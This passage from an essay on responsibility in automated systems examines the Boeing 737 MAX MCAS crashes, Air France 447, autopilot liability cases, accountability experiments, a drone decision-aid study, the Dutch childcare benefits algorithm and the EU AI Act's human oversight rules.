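Lion Air considered such training in 2017, but a Boeing pilot talked the airline out of it. The sessions would probably not have covered a system the instructors had never heard of, but Boeing still discouraged an airline from doing more for its pilots.

Boeing said in its defence that MCAS was part of how the aircraft handled, not a separate system for pilots to operate, and that pilots already had a checklist for a runaway stabiliser. This defence has some merit, since a pilot can switch off a motor without knowing why it is running. But she first has to recognise the problem. A typical runaway continues until somebody stops it, whereas MCAS paused for five seconds whenever the pilot trimmed, which could make it look as if she had solved the problem. Boeing could have explained the pause in a paragraph of the manual at almost no cost.

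The pilots also lacked an alert that should have shown when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software mistake, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, about a fifth of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in 2017, planned to correct it in 2020, and kept delivering aircraft without telling the airlines. Boeing argued that the alert only supplemented the information pilots needed to fly safely. That may be true for a crew in the middle of the emergency, who already had too many alerts. But it is a poor excuse for leaving mechanics without the alert, which could have led them to the bad sensor before the Lion Air crash.

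After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines on 7 November 2018 to add the fault's symptoms to the manual and to instruct pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Boeing told airlines about MCAS by name a few days later. The Ethiopian crew therefore had information that the Lion Air crews had lacked, but they had not practiced handling the fault in a simulator.

The FAA had also estimated, in December 2018, that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying because it expected the new instructions to control the risk until Boeing finished a fix. It was relying on pilots to make up for a fault it knew was dangerous. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after most other authorities had.

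### Time

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted by mistake. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Pilots will quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and correct it.
2. A false activation will therefore cause extra work and reduce safety margins, but it will not cause a crash.
3. It therefore counts as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".
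4. A system with a hazard of that kind may depend on a single sensor.

The rest of the argument follows from the first step. If pilots might respond too late, a false activation could be catastrophic, and the rules do not allow a design in which one failed part could cause a catastrophe.

Boeing tested the first step in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The pilots felt the force on the column, saw the trim wheel turn and responded. But the NTSB found that Boeing had not simulated the false sensor reading that would make MCAS act. The test pilots therefore had only one problem to identify, without the shaking column and disagreeing displays that the crews on the real flights faced at the same time.

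The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, and the committee found no evidence that it had told the FAA, airlines or pilots about the test pilot's slower response. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds and the captain began to trim it back up about three seconds later, so his response took about 12 seconds.

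That comparison is imperfect, because the 2012 test concerned the earlier version of MCAS and the first push did not cause the Ethiopian crash. Ten seconds was also not a deadline in every situation, since the Lion Air captain kept control for several minutes. But Boeing learned from the test that a few seconds could decide the outcome. Van den Hoven's rule that effort should match the expected harm would have required Boeing to run more tests, with ordinary airline pilots and all the alerts.

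Boeing replied that it had followed FAA guidance and used the same assumptions for all its models. KNKT agreed that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines, although they proved wrong. The FAA therefore bears part of the responsibility. A study by the FAA and the industry had concluded in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory, but the guidance still allowed such assumptions when Boeing designed the MAX.

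It does not clear Boeing, though. The NTSB points out that the permission to assume a correct response depends partly on the manufacturer showing that its controls and warnings minimize crew errors. A manufacturer may count on pilots to do their part if it has first made that part manageable. Boeing relied on the pilots' response to justify using a single sensor, but when that sensor failed, it caused the confusion that delayed their response.

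Any party to the design could have easily broken this circle. Every aircraft had two sensors, and Boeing needed only to have MCAS compare them. One of its engineers had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

### Ability

The Ethiopian crew followed the checklist when they used the cutout switches, but they then needed the trim wheel, which sits beside each pilot's knee and is linked by cables to the stabiliser. The air's pressure on the stabiliser grows with the square of the aircraft's speed, so it is almost twice as great at 350 knots as at 250. Pulling on the column adds to the load. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft had passed its 340-knot speed limit. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019) records that the first officer tried the wheel and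 told the captain that it was not working.

Pilots of early 737s learned to get around this by letting the nose drop for a moment, which took the load off the stabiliser, and turning the wheel quickly before pulling up again. Later manuals left the technique out, and a crew a few thousand feet above the ground would have been reluctant to try it.

Boeing could have helped pilots by keeping the cutout switches from earlier 737s, one of which turned off only the automatic trim and left pilots with their electric trim switches. On the MAX, either cutout switch turned off both the automatic trim and the pilots' switches. Boeing also admitted in 2019 that its simulator software had not correctly reproduced the force on the trim wheel, so even an airline that wanted to train its pilots to trim by hand could not have done so properly.

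The defence is that the crew should never have needed so much strength. The FAA's instructions said pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force before turning it off, and the Ethiopian crew did not do so fully. They also left the power high. Both points are correct and matter for training. But the instructions presented using the electric trim first as optional, when for this crew it was essential. The airline had four months to practise the procedure with its crews, and shares responsibility for their lack of preparation.

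### Authority

Both captains had full legal authority and switches that would stop MCAS. But Boeing had let the software move the stabiliser even when a pilot was pulling back on the control column, and had not told pilots it could do this. A pilot had complete authority over the stabiliser only if he knew which of his controls still worked.

People on the ground also needed authority. The FAA lets some Boeing employees check the company's designs on its behalf, and they can do this well only if they can refuse approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the findings of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) summarizes the main criticisms, which were that these employees faced "undue pressures" and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS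 to judge Boeing's work on it. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of such employees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. The people who knew the aircraft best depended on its manufacturer for their careers, so they faced the conflicting demands on an overseer that Thompson describes.

The FAA said in its defence that it had followed its normal process, and that delegation lets it concentrate on the riskiest parts of a design. But the FAA can identify those parts only if someone there understands the design well enough. The process depended on what Boeing disclosed, and Boeing's failure to disclose the change to MCAS made the riskiest parts harder to identify, but the FAA still had a duty to ask.

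### Could a well-trained crew have recovered?

Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* that Boeing said the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. The crew on the evening before the Lion Air crash did roughly that, although they had a third pilot in the cockpit and worked it out only after the plane's nose had been pushed down several times. KNKT also criticised the crew who died. The first officer was slow to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and instructors had noted similar weaknesses in both pilots' training.

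The dispute became sharper over the Ethiopian crash. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributes the crash solely to MCAS acting on false data. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but thought the crew could have recovered by using existing procedures to manage the trim and engine power. The Ethiopians left these comments out of their report, so the NTSB published them itself (NTSB 2022). In further comments, it disputed several other findings, including that a sensor had failed because of an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor (NTSB 2023). France's investigators also published their own comments, which Flightradar24 notes was unusual.

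Each side had something at stake. The Ethiopian state owned the airline, and the NTSB represented the country that had built and certified the aircraft. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, said that ignoring the other factors meant missing safety lessons. He seems right, because airlines need to know why a crew who had chosen the correct switches left the engines near full power.

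But Boeing could have seriously breached its duty even if the NTSB's view of the crew is right. The NTSB itself had written in 2019 that designers should limit the consequences of human error. Van den Hoven's definition also requires more than the possibility of recovery, so competent crews should be able to recover reliably. Of the three crews who met this fault, only one recovered. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that Boeing could not safely assume crews would recover every time.

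### What has changed in the aircraft and the law

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Its account of the review (FAA, 2021) begins with two safety issues, MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands. According to Boeing, MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once, and never pushes harder than a pilot can overcome with the column. The alert for disagreeing sensors now works on every aircraft. The manuals now describe MCAS, and pilots have to practise in a simulator.

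These changes provide most of what the crews lacked. The trim wheel is still heavy at high speed, but pilots should rarely need to turn it then. If the two sensors disagree, the computer still can't identify which one is wrong, so it has to turn MCAS off and leave the crew to deal with the other warnings.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Three of its requirements closely match the failures on the MAX:

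- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it lets a manufacturer's employees approve that feature.
- New airliner designs must have a crew-alerting system that helps pilots decide which problem to deal with first.

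The last requirement was awkward for Boeing because the MAX has an older alerting system and two versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, still lacked approval. The original law gave them until the end of 2022 to get it. Boeing argued that pilots would be less safe if they had to switch between versions with different alerts. Congress accepted a compromise, which the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes. The full requirement applies only to designs whose makers applied for approval on or after 27 December 2020. In return, every MAX must eventually have a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, and a third, "synthetic" estimate of the angle of attack, which a computer calculates from other measurements.

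Boeing's argument has some merit, since confusion in a mixed fleet is a real danger. But it would have been weaker if Boeing had modernised the alerts on the first MAX. The compromise at least improves the aircraft that pilots already fly. In Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), a company pilot explains that a crew with a faulty sensor currently must work through a long checklist, which the new system will shorten considerably.

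The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026. FAA (2026) reports that it first required changes to the flight-control software and the alerting system. It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), the MAX 10 is the first commercial aircraft to meet the 2020 law's full requirements. Its approval also triggered two deadlines for the other MAX models. From October 2027, a newly built MAX must have the two improvements to receive the certificate it needs to fly, and from October 2029 every MAX must have them to operate. Until then, airlines can keep flying older aircraft without them, so some may still lack them more than ten years after the Lion Air crash.

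### The court cases

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two employees had misled the FAA about the change to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility and avoided a trial by agreeing to pay 2.5 billion dollars, most of it to airlines, and to improve its compliance programme. In 2022, a jury acquitted the only individual charged, the technical pilot who had asked to leave MCAS out of the manual. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat.

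According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Justice Department found in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud, but agreed a year later not to prosecute in return for 1.1 billion dollars in fines, compensation and safety measures. Fortune (2025) reports that the deal let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. The trial judge doubted that the deal served the public but dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he thought he had no power to refuse. The victims' families appealed. On 31 March 2026, the appeals court ruled that prosecutors had respected the families' right to be consulted and that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. In May it declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

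The appeals court wrote that pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS had caused the crashes. That explanation fits the fraud charge but leaves out the single sensor, the untested response time and the heavy trim wheel. A fraud trial would not have settled whether Boeing owed pilots a better design.

The civil cases have not settled it either. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight, so juries decide only how much it must pay. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports the August 2026 verdict of the third federal jury in Illinois. Investors have also sued Boeing for hiding safety problems, but in July an appeals court overturned the ruling that had let them sue as a group. In another suit, subsidiaries of the airline Norwegian claim that Boeing overstated the MAX's safety when it sold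 them the aircraft. In August they were still asking a judge to make a former Boeing executive testify about what the company's leaders knew while the MAX was being developed.

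## If the conditions were missing, is the operator still to blame?

A manufacturer and a pilot can both fail on the same flight, so Boeing's failures do not settle whether the MAX crews were to blame. When an operator lacks one of the enabling conditions, her blame depends mainly on whether she could have known it was missing and whether she could have fixed the problem or declined the task.

### Four captains and a faulty radar

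Imagine four captains who each fly into a thunderstorm at night because the weather radar is not working properly.

| | She could have had it repaired or stayed on the ground | She could not |
|---|---|---|
| **She could have known** | Mechanics wrote the fault in the aircraft's log, which captains must read before departure. She skipped it | The radar fails over the ocean, and a message on the display reports the failure |
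| **She could not have known** | A repair shop set the radar wrongly, so it shows heavy storms as light rain. It passes the test before departure | The radar starts to show heavy storms as light rain halfway across the ocean |

The captain who skipped the log is to blame. She did not know about the fault, but ignorance she brought on herself is no excuse, and she could easily have found out and had a safe alternative. She is perhaps less to blame than a captain who read the entry and left anyway, since that captain would have knowingly risked lives.

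The captain whose radar fails over the ocean is not to blame for lacking radar, but she is still responsible for how she uses what she has left. She can ask controllers and other crews where the storms are, and we can blame her if she instead carries on as though nothing had happened.

The captain with the wrongly set radar could have stayed on the ground, but she had no reason to. She is no more to blame than the captain whose radar develops the same fault in flight. Innocent ignorance excuses a person completely, whereas someone who lacks control is still responsible for whatever she can do. But if lightning flashes during the flight where the display shows light rain, the captain has reason to doubt the radar, and from then on she must fly as if it had failed.

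Whether someone could have declined is often a matter of degree. *Behind Human Error* (1994), by the engineering psychologist David Woods and three colleagues, describes aircraft that queue for take-off after de-icing. The fluid gradually loses its effect, but a captain who goes back for more loses her place in the queue. In several accidents, crews took off after waiting too long. These captains could have declined, since avoiding a delay is a poor reason to take off with ice on the wings. But if an airline punishes captains who turn back, declining is harder, and a captain who gives in deserves somewhat less blame.

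Operators are not excused by helplessness they brought on themselves, just as they are not excused by self-inflicted ignorance. A captain who knowingly leaves without a radar cannot use her inability to see storms over the ocean as an excuse. Likewise, "epistemic enslavement" to a display excuses a pilot only if she took reasonable steps beforehand to find out how far she could trust it.

It is less clear what such a person is to blame for. The philosopher Holly Smith, in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), calls the earlier failure a "benighting act". Suppose two captains skip the log and only one meets a storm. They were equally careless, so it seems unfair to think worse of the unlucky one, even though only her passengers are hurt. Probably both deserve the same blame for their carelessness, but only one has injuries to explain and perhaps to compensate for.

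### Blame is not a fixed sum

Suppose investigators find that the airline had neglected its radars for months. This does not necessarily reduce the blame of the captain who skipped the log, as it would if the two were splitting a fixed total, with 60 per cent going to the airline and 40 to the captain. Courts often divide compensation this way because the total is fixed. If the injuries cost a million dollars, every dollar the airline pays reduces what others have to pay.

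Blame is not a fixed total divided among everyone at fault. If it were, a burglar would be half as guilty if he brought an accomplice, and the captain would be less to blame each time investigators found another mistake at the airline, even one that had no effect on her.

Another person's failure can reduce the operator's blame, but only by changing what she could have known or done. Suppose a mechanic signs for a radar repair that he never carried out. If the operator relied on his signature, she has an excuse. If she saw the radar's failure message and left anyway, she was reckless, and neither person's wrongdoing changes how much the other is to blame.

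### The moral crumple zone

The public often blames the operator before anyone has asked what she could have known or done. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator becomes a moral crumple zone when she takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which she had only limited control. This protects the system, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

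Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, compares three cases:

| Case | What the operators knew | Whom the press blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant, 1979 | They knew that something was wrong, but had no direct reading of a crucial water level | Mainly the operators |
| Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, 1980s | The screen indicated that the patient had not received a dose, when in fact the patient had | The computer |
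| Air France Flight 447, 2009 | They had a stall warning, among many other alarms | Mainly the pilots |

The Therac-25 technicians were in much the same position as the captain whose radar passed its test. Apart from patients' reports of pain, they had no way to know that the machine was giving massive overdoses. They deserved no blame for the error, and the press did not blame them. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Working from bad information, the operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that would have cooled the reactor.

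Elish thinks moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish studies three cases, mostly through American news coverage, which can only suggest this pattern. Her concept describes blame that falls on the wrong person, so before applying it we need an account of how much blame the operator deserves.

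### Air France 447

The crew of Flight 447, who stalled their aircraft after its speed sensors iced up, are a harder case. Lowering the nose would have ended the stall, and every pilot learns this early on. Elish accepts that the crew had enough information to react. But she argues that they were in a poor position to act on it, for several reasons:

- The two pilots' sticks were not linked, so neither could feel that one was pulling while the other pushed.
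- At extreme angles the computers rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, it started again, so the right action set off the alarm.
- The two co-pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where they mainly monitored the automation.
- Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

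In Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), Elish adds that modern pilots rarely fly by hand at that altitude and in such weather. So the main thing the crew lacked was ability. A pilot can't easily tell how badly she would handle an emergency she has never practised, but her airline can find out in a simulator. This excuses much of what the crew did, but not all of it, because in over four minutes they never tried the standard remedy for long enough.

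French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were criminally responsible for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. In 2023 a lower court acquitted both. It found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court thought they could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks, including icing sensors and inadequate training. Both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus (2026) points out that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019.

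The appeal court held Airbus and Air France "solely and entirely responsible" for the 2009 Atlantic crash. The court was right that poor training reduced what the pilots were able to do, but that does not make the companies solely responsible. The companies' negligence and the pilots' mistakes do not excuse each other. The official accident report had focused mainly on the pilots, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

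### Autopilots in court

American courts have usually been more lenient toward manufacturers. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) reviewed decades of lawsuits over autopilots. They found that designers' liability mostly did not increase as machines took over more of the flying, although they had expected it to.

| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962) | A passenger aircraft hit a mountain, allegedly because the crew had accidentally moved an unguarded switch | The autopilot's manufacturer won, because its manual had warned about the switch |
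| *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968) | An autopilot malfunction caused a sudden manoeuvre that injured a passenger | An appeal court put the burden on the airline to prove that it could not have known of or prevented the cause |
| *Klein v. United States* (1975) | A small aircraft crashed in the turbulence behind a jet | The court held the pilot responsible, partly for not using the autopilot |
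| *Federal Insurance v. Piper Aircraft* | An autopilot malfunctioned when it should have disengaged | The aircraft's manufacturer lost |

The Piper case was unusual because enough evidence survived to show what the autopilot had done, whereas most crashes destroy that evidence. Elish and Hwang conclude that the pilot, and usually the airline through him, is responsible whether he uses the autopilot, leaves it off, misuses it or follows its faulty information. They call such an operator a "liability sponge".

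The Goldsmith ruling is the least convincing of the four, since a warning in a manual does not stop a sleeve from catching on a switch. But the cases show less about blame than the phrase "liability sponge" suggests, because an airline may have to compensate a passenger even if neither it nor its pilot did anything wrong. We also can't infer from a handful of cases how often each side wins, although aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that victories over autopilot manufacturers are extremely rare.

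Certification can have the same effect as these rulings. FAA guidance for small aircraft assumes that once a pilot recognises an autopilot malfunction, she needs up to three seconds to start correcting it in cruise and one second on an approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies supporting these figures. As Elish observes, an autopilot that gives the pilot the specified time counts as working correctly. If the aircraft then crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

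### The double bind

Woods described a related trap in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). He imagines a computer that asks its user for data and then offers a solution, which she can only accept or reject. She is responsible for the result and can, in principle, overrule the machine. In practice, Woods expected some users to always find a reason to reject the advice. Others would never reject it, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. By contrast, when we refer a problem to a human specialist, we generally hand over both authority and responsibility.

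*Behind Human Error* calls this a responsibility-authority double bind, in which people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to do what they think necessary. Whatever they choose, others can find fault with it afterwards. Suppose a captain gets a warning to shut down an engine but suspects a faulty sensor. If she shuts down a healthy engine, critics will ask why she didn't use her judgement, and if she keeps it running and it burns, they will ask why she ignored the warning.

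One remedy is to judge her by what she knew at the time. If nine out of ten such warnings are genuine and the aircraft can fly safely on its other engine, shutting the engine down is the right decision, even if the warning turns out to be false. This makes the blame fairer, but it doesn't give her more authority. Woods's remedy is to design computers that give users evidence to decide with, rather than a finished solution.

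### Give control back, or keep the captain responsible?

The management scholar W. David Holford argues that cockpit automation has separated pilots' responsibility from their control. Pilots still formally have ultimate responsibility and final authority, but automation has taken over much of the decision-making and left them less able to act when something unexpected happens.

Some researchers would spread responsibility over everything that acts in the cockpit, including the machines. Holford warns that this could speed up the loss of pilots' skills and would rely on technology that adapts poorly to unforeseen events. A further objection is that a computer cannot explain itself to a bereaved family or learn from a reprimand. These objections don't count against holding designers responsible. Elish and Hwang want to do so because they regard a computer as an extension of the engineers who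 built it.

Holford proposes redesigning the cockpit, and the work in it, so that pilots regain meaningful control. He draws on philosophers who think that skilled people respond to a situation directly, as a cyclist balances without calculating. Pilots develop this ability by gradually mastering the aircraft, and he argues that software can interfere by showing them only its own limited picture of the situation. Flight 447 offers some support for his argument, because its sticks were not linked, and a pilot who had felt his colleague pulling might have understood the problem. But pilots' natural reactions can also mislead them badly, especially in cloud, and Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall. Holford's proposal is strongest where it gives pilots more practice and better feedback without removing protections that work.

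A more traditional view is that the captain should remain responsible for everything, whatever the machines do, because her undivided responsibility itself makes flying safer:

1. In an emergency, one person must be able to decide at once.
2. People check less carefully when they expect somebody else to answer for mistakes.
3. A captain who will have to answer for everything cannot expect this.
4. She will therefore check more carefully.

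The first step is right, but it supports undivided *authority*, not sole responsibility. The second step also applies to engineers, who may test their software less carefully if they expect the captain to take the blame. Blaming one party doesn't require blaming the other less, so the captain can be fully responsible for her decisions while the manufacturer is fully responsible for its design.

### Does accountability make people more careful?

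Experiments partly support the claim that people who have to answer for their work check it more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid, and made some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups missed fewer events that the aid failed to announce, and followed fewer of its wrong directions, than students who were not accountable.

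*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar experiment, in which 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat. Their automated aid was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes, unless they were accountable.

However, Mosier and colleagues had found no significant effect with airline pilots. This is probably because pilots already answer for their flying with their licences and sometimes their lives, so an experimenter can add little accountability.

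None of these experiments compared sole responsibility with shared responsibility. If the students in the 2000 experiment had reliable gauges in front of them, as in Skitka's earlier experiment, accountability gave them a reason to look at information they already had. Accountability could not have helped a Therac-25 technician, whose screen was wrong and who had nothing to compare it with.

### Who is responsible for the drone?

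A designer can also make an operator more accurate by leaving her fewer ways to make a mistake. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects operators' sense of responsibility. They analysed results from 274 people recruited online, who each watched ten 40-second videos from a self-flying delivery drone. In each video the drone got into trouble, for example in bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

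A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. The available actions always included the correct one until the last round, when every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

| | One action available | Two, four or six available |
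|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility | Felt less responsible than every other group | No significant differences between these groups |
| Accuracy in the first nine rounds | Higher than in every other group | No significant differences |
| Time to decide | Shorter than in every other group | No significant differences |

Participants with one action also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Their ratings of the developer did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. Faas and colleagues say in their abstract that judgements of the AI did not change, but their detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. Either way, people who felt less responsible did not clearly shift that responsibility to anyone else.

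The gain in accuracy is unsurprising, since a participant whose only available action was correct could hardly go wrong. The result for responsibility is harder to interpret, because participants with more choice made more mistakes in the earlier rounds and some may have felt responsible for the resulting crashes. If they were thinking only of the last round, having more options made them readier to accept undeserved blame for a crash that nobody could have prevented.

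### When removing the choice makes the system safer

If removing the operator's choice prevents harm, the designer should usually remove it. A pilot has no right to a choice that endangers her passengers. But the machine's mistakes count as well as hers, as they do with hard limits in the cockpit. Suppose an automated aid is wrong in 20 of 1,000 emergencies. An operator who can refuse its advice catches 12 of these errors but refuses good advice five times, with equally bad results. There are then 13 failures instead of 20, so she should keep the choice. If she refused good advice 30 times, there would be 38 failures, and the passengers would be safer if she could not refuse it. The drone experiment cannot settle such cases, because its AI never removed the right answer when there was one.

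Removing only the worst options may be a poor compromise. In the experiment, people with two actions felt as responsible as people with six, but they were no more accurate. Faas and colleagues also warn against pseudo-choices, where the operator's alternative could never solve the problem. For example, participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than two per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

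It matters how responsible an operator feels if the designer still needs her to pay attention. Cummings (2006) warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that an interface can weaken users' sense of responsibility and so erode accountability, which makes the degree of automation an ethical decision as well as a technical one. A designer who takes away the operator's choice therefore shouldn't count on her to catch the machine's errors.

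He should also stop describing her as the person who decides. If the drone's software leaves her only one button to press, the company should have the software act by itself, record the decision as the company's, and take responsibility for the crash.

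## Does the same duty hold where people work with algorithms?

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to choose which childcare benefit applications its case officers should check. The officers then decided whether an application was fraudulent, so a person was officially in charge of every accusation. Yet families had to repay tens of thousands of euros over mistakes as small as a missing signature, and the authorities removed some children from their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Sattlegger and colleagues' analysis of the case is the most detailed published application of meta-task responsibility.

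### How the algorithm chose cases

Civil servants and data specialists in the benefits department built the model. It gave each application a risk score based on several dozen weighted indicators, such as income, the number of children, and the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each month, officers reviewed every application that scored above 0.8, plus the next 30 to 100 highest-scoring ones, depending on how much time they had. The system approved the rest automatically.

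Until October 2018, the score also went up if the applicant was not Dutch. The model adjusted its weights using the cases that officers had checked. Since they checked only the cases it had selected, it had little data for correcting mistakes in the ones it had passed.

The officer saw the total score but not the reasons for it. If an application scored 0.85, she could not tell whether this was because of a debt, a low income or a foreign passport. She was also not allowed to decide that a flagged application needed no review.

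Sattlegger and colleagues assign the duties roughly as follows.

| Responsibility | Developers | Managers | Case officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Build a system that screens applications for fraud | Not listed separately | Assess the flagged applications |
| Negative task | Avoid harming innocent applicants, and leave officers able to answer for their decisions | Not listed separately | Avoid accusing innocent people or judging anyone by ethnicity |
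| Supervisory | See to it that officers treat the score only as an indication | See to it that developers let officers judge independently | See to it that applicants give correct information |
| Meta-task | Make it possible for officers to use the model responsibly | The same, together with the developers | None |

They conclude that the developers and senior managers neglected their meta-task responsibility, because the officers depended on a score they could not assess. This is clearly right about how the model selected cases, but less clearly so about the officers' decisions. Once an officer had opened a file, she could check the hours and signatures herself, and unlike people in an epistemic niche, she did not have to decide within seconds. A high score may still have made her more suspicious. Sattlegger and colleagues think it probably did, but the official reports and inquiries they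 used did not show how freely officers could disagree with the model.

It is also odd that the officers have no meta-task responsibility, because on the paper's own definition the person with the task shares the duty to make it possible. An officer could not redesign the model, but she could ask what the score meant and report that nobody would tell her. Sattlegger and colleagues accept something close to this when they give her a duty to check the model and raise concerns.

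They also argue that it would be unfair to hold the developers, officers or applicants morally responsible, because none of them met the necessary conditions. That seems too generous to the developers. Pressure from above may reduce their blame, but they deliberately included nationality in the model and decided what the officers would see. Sattlegger and colleagues could not identify which individuals had which duties, and had to assign many of the duties to whole departments. Identifying the individuals would have been much easier if the tax authority had appointed named overseers, as Thompson recommends.

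### Would an explanation have been enough?

Suppose the officer's screen had shown that an application scored 0.85 because the applicant was a single parent with a low income who lived far from the childcare centre. The officer would have seen that none of this was evidence of fraud. If nationality had been one of the reasons shown, she could have reported that too.

But then she opens the file and finds that the parent forgot to sign a form. An explanation of the score would not have changed what happened next. Under the authority's all-or-nothing approach, the family had to repay up to five years of benefits in full. If the total was more than 3,000 euros, the authority automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and the family lost the right to pay in instalments.

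Between 2012 and 2019, the authority put that label on 25,000 to 35,000 people, and it was wrong in 94 per cent of cases. The label was based on the amount of money, not the risk score, so this figure is not the model's error rate.

Under such a harsh rule, a more accurate model could have done more harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 families have made an honest mistake, and the officers have time to check 100 files. If they choose files at random, they will find about five of the mistakes. If a good model helps them find 40, eight times as many families will have to repay everything.

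The authority also had a financial reason to be harsh. The Ministry of Social Affairs pressed it to pay for enforcement out of repayments and fines, while the cabinet was cutting its budget. Officers did complain to their managers, one of whom noted their frustration at being unable to help the families. The department's legal advisers replied that the authority was only carrying out the law, and nothing changed.

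The officers therefore knew enough to object but lacked the authority to act on their objections. Better software could not have given them that authority, but ministers and parliament could have, by changing the law. Sattlegger and colleagues acknowledge that the harm came mainly from the sanctions, and extend meta-task responsibility to the ministries and parliament. The second clause of van den Hoven's definition supports this extension, since it requires that people can do the task without harming anyone.

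The applicants also had a task, to fill in the form correctly, and some could not read Dutch well. After the authority published information in other languages, applicants seem to have made fewer mistakes, and nationality no longer helped the model predict mistakes. The authority had apparently been treating difficulty with the form as a warning sign of fraud, when it could have translated the instructions years earlier.

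### The duty in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns much of this duty into law. It imposes obligations on "providers", who develop an AI system, and "deployers", who use it in their work. The strictest rules apply to high-risk uses, including systems that help public authorities decide whether to grant or reclaim benefits. The Dutch tax authority built its own model, so under the Act it would have been both provider and deployer.

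According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
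- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

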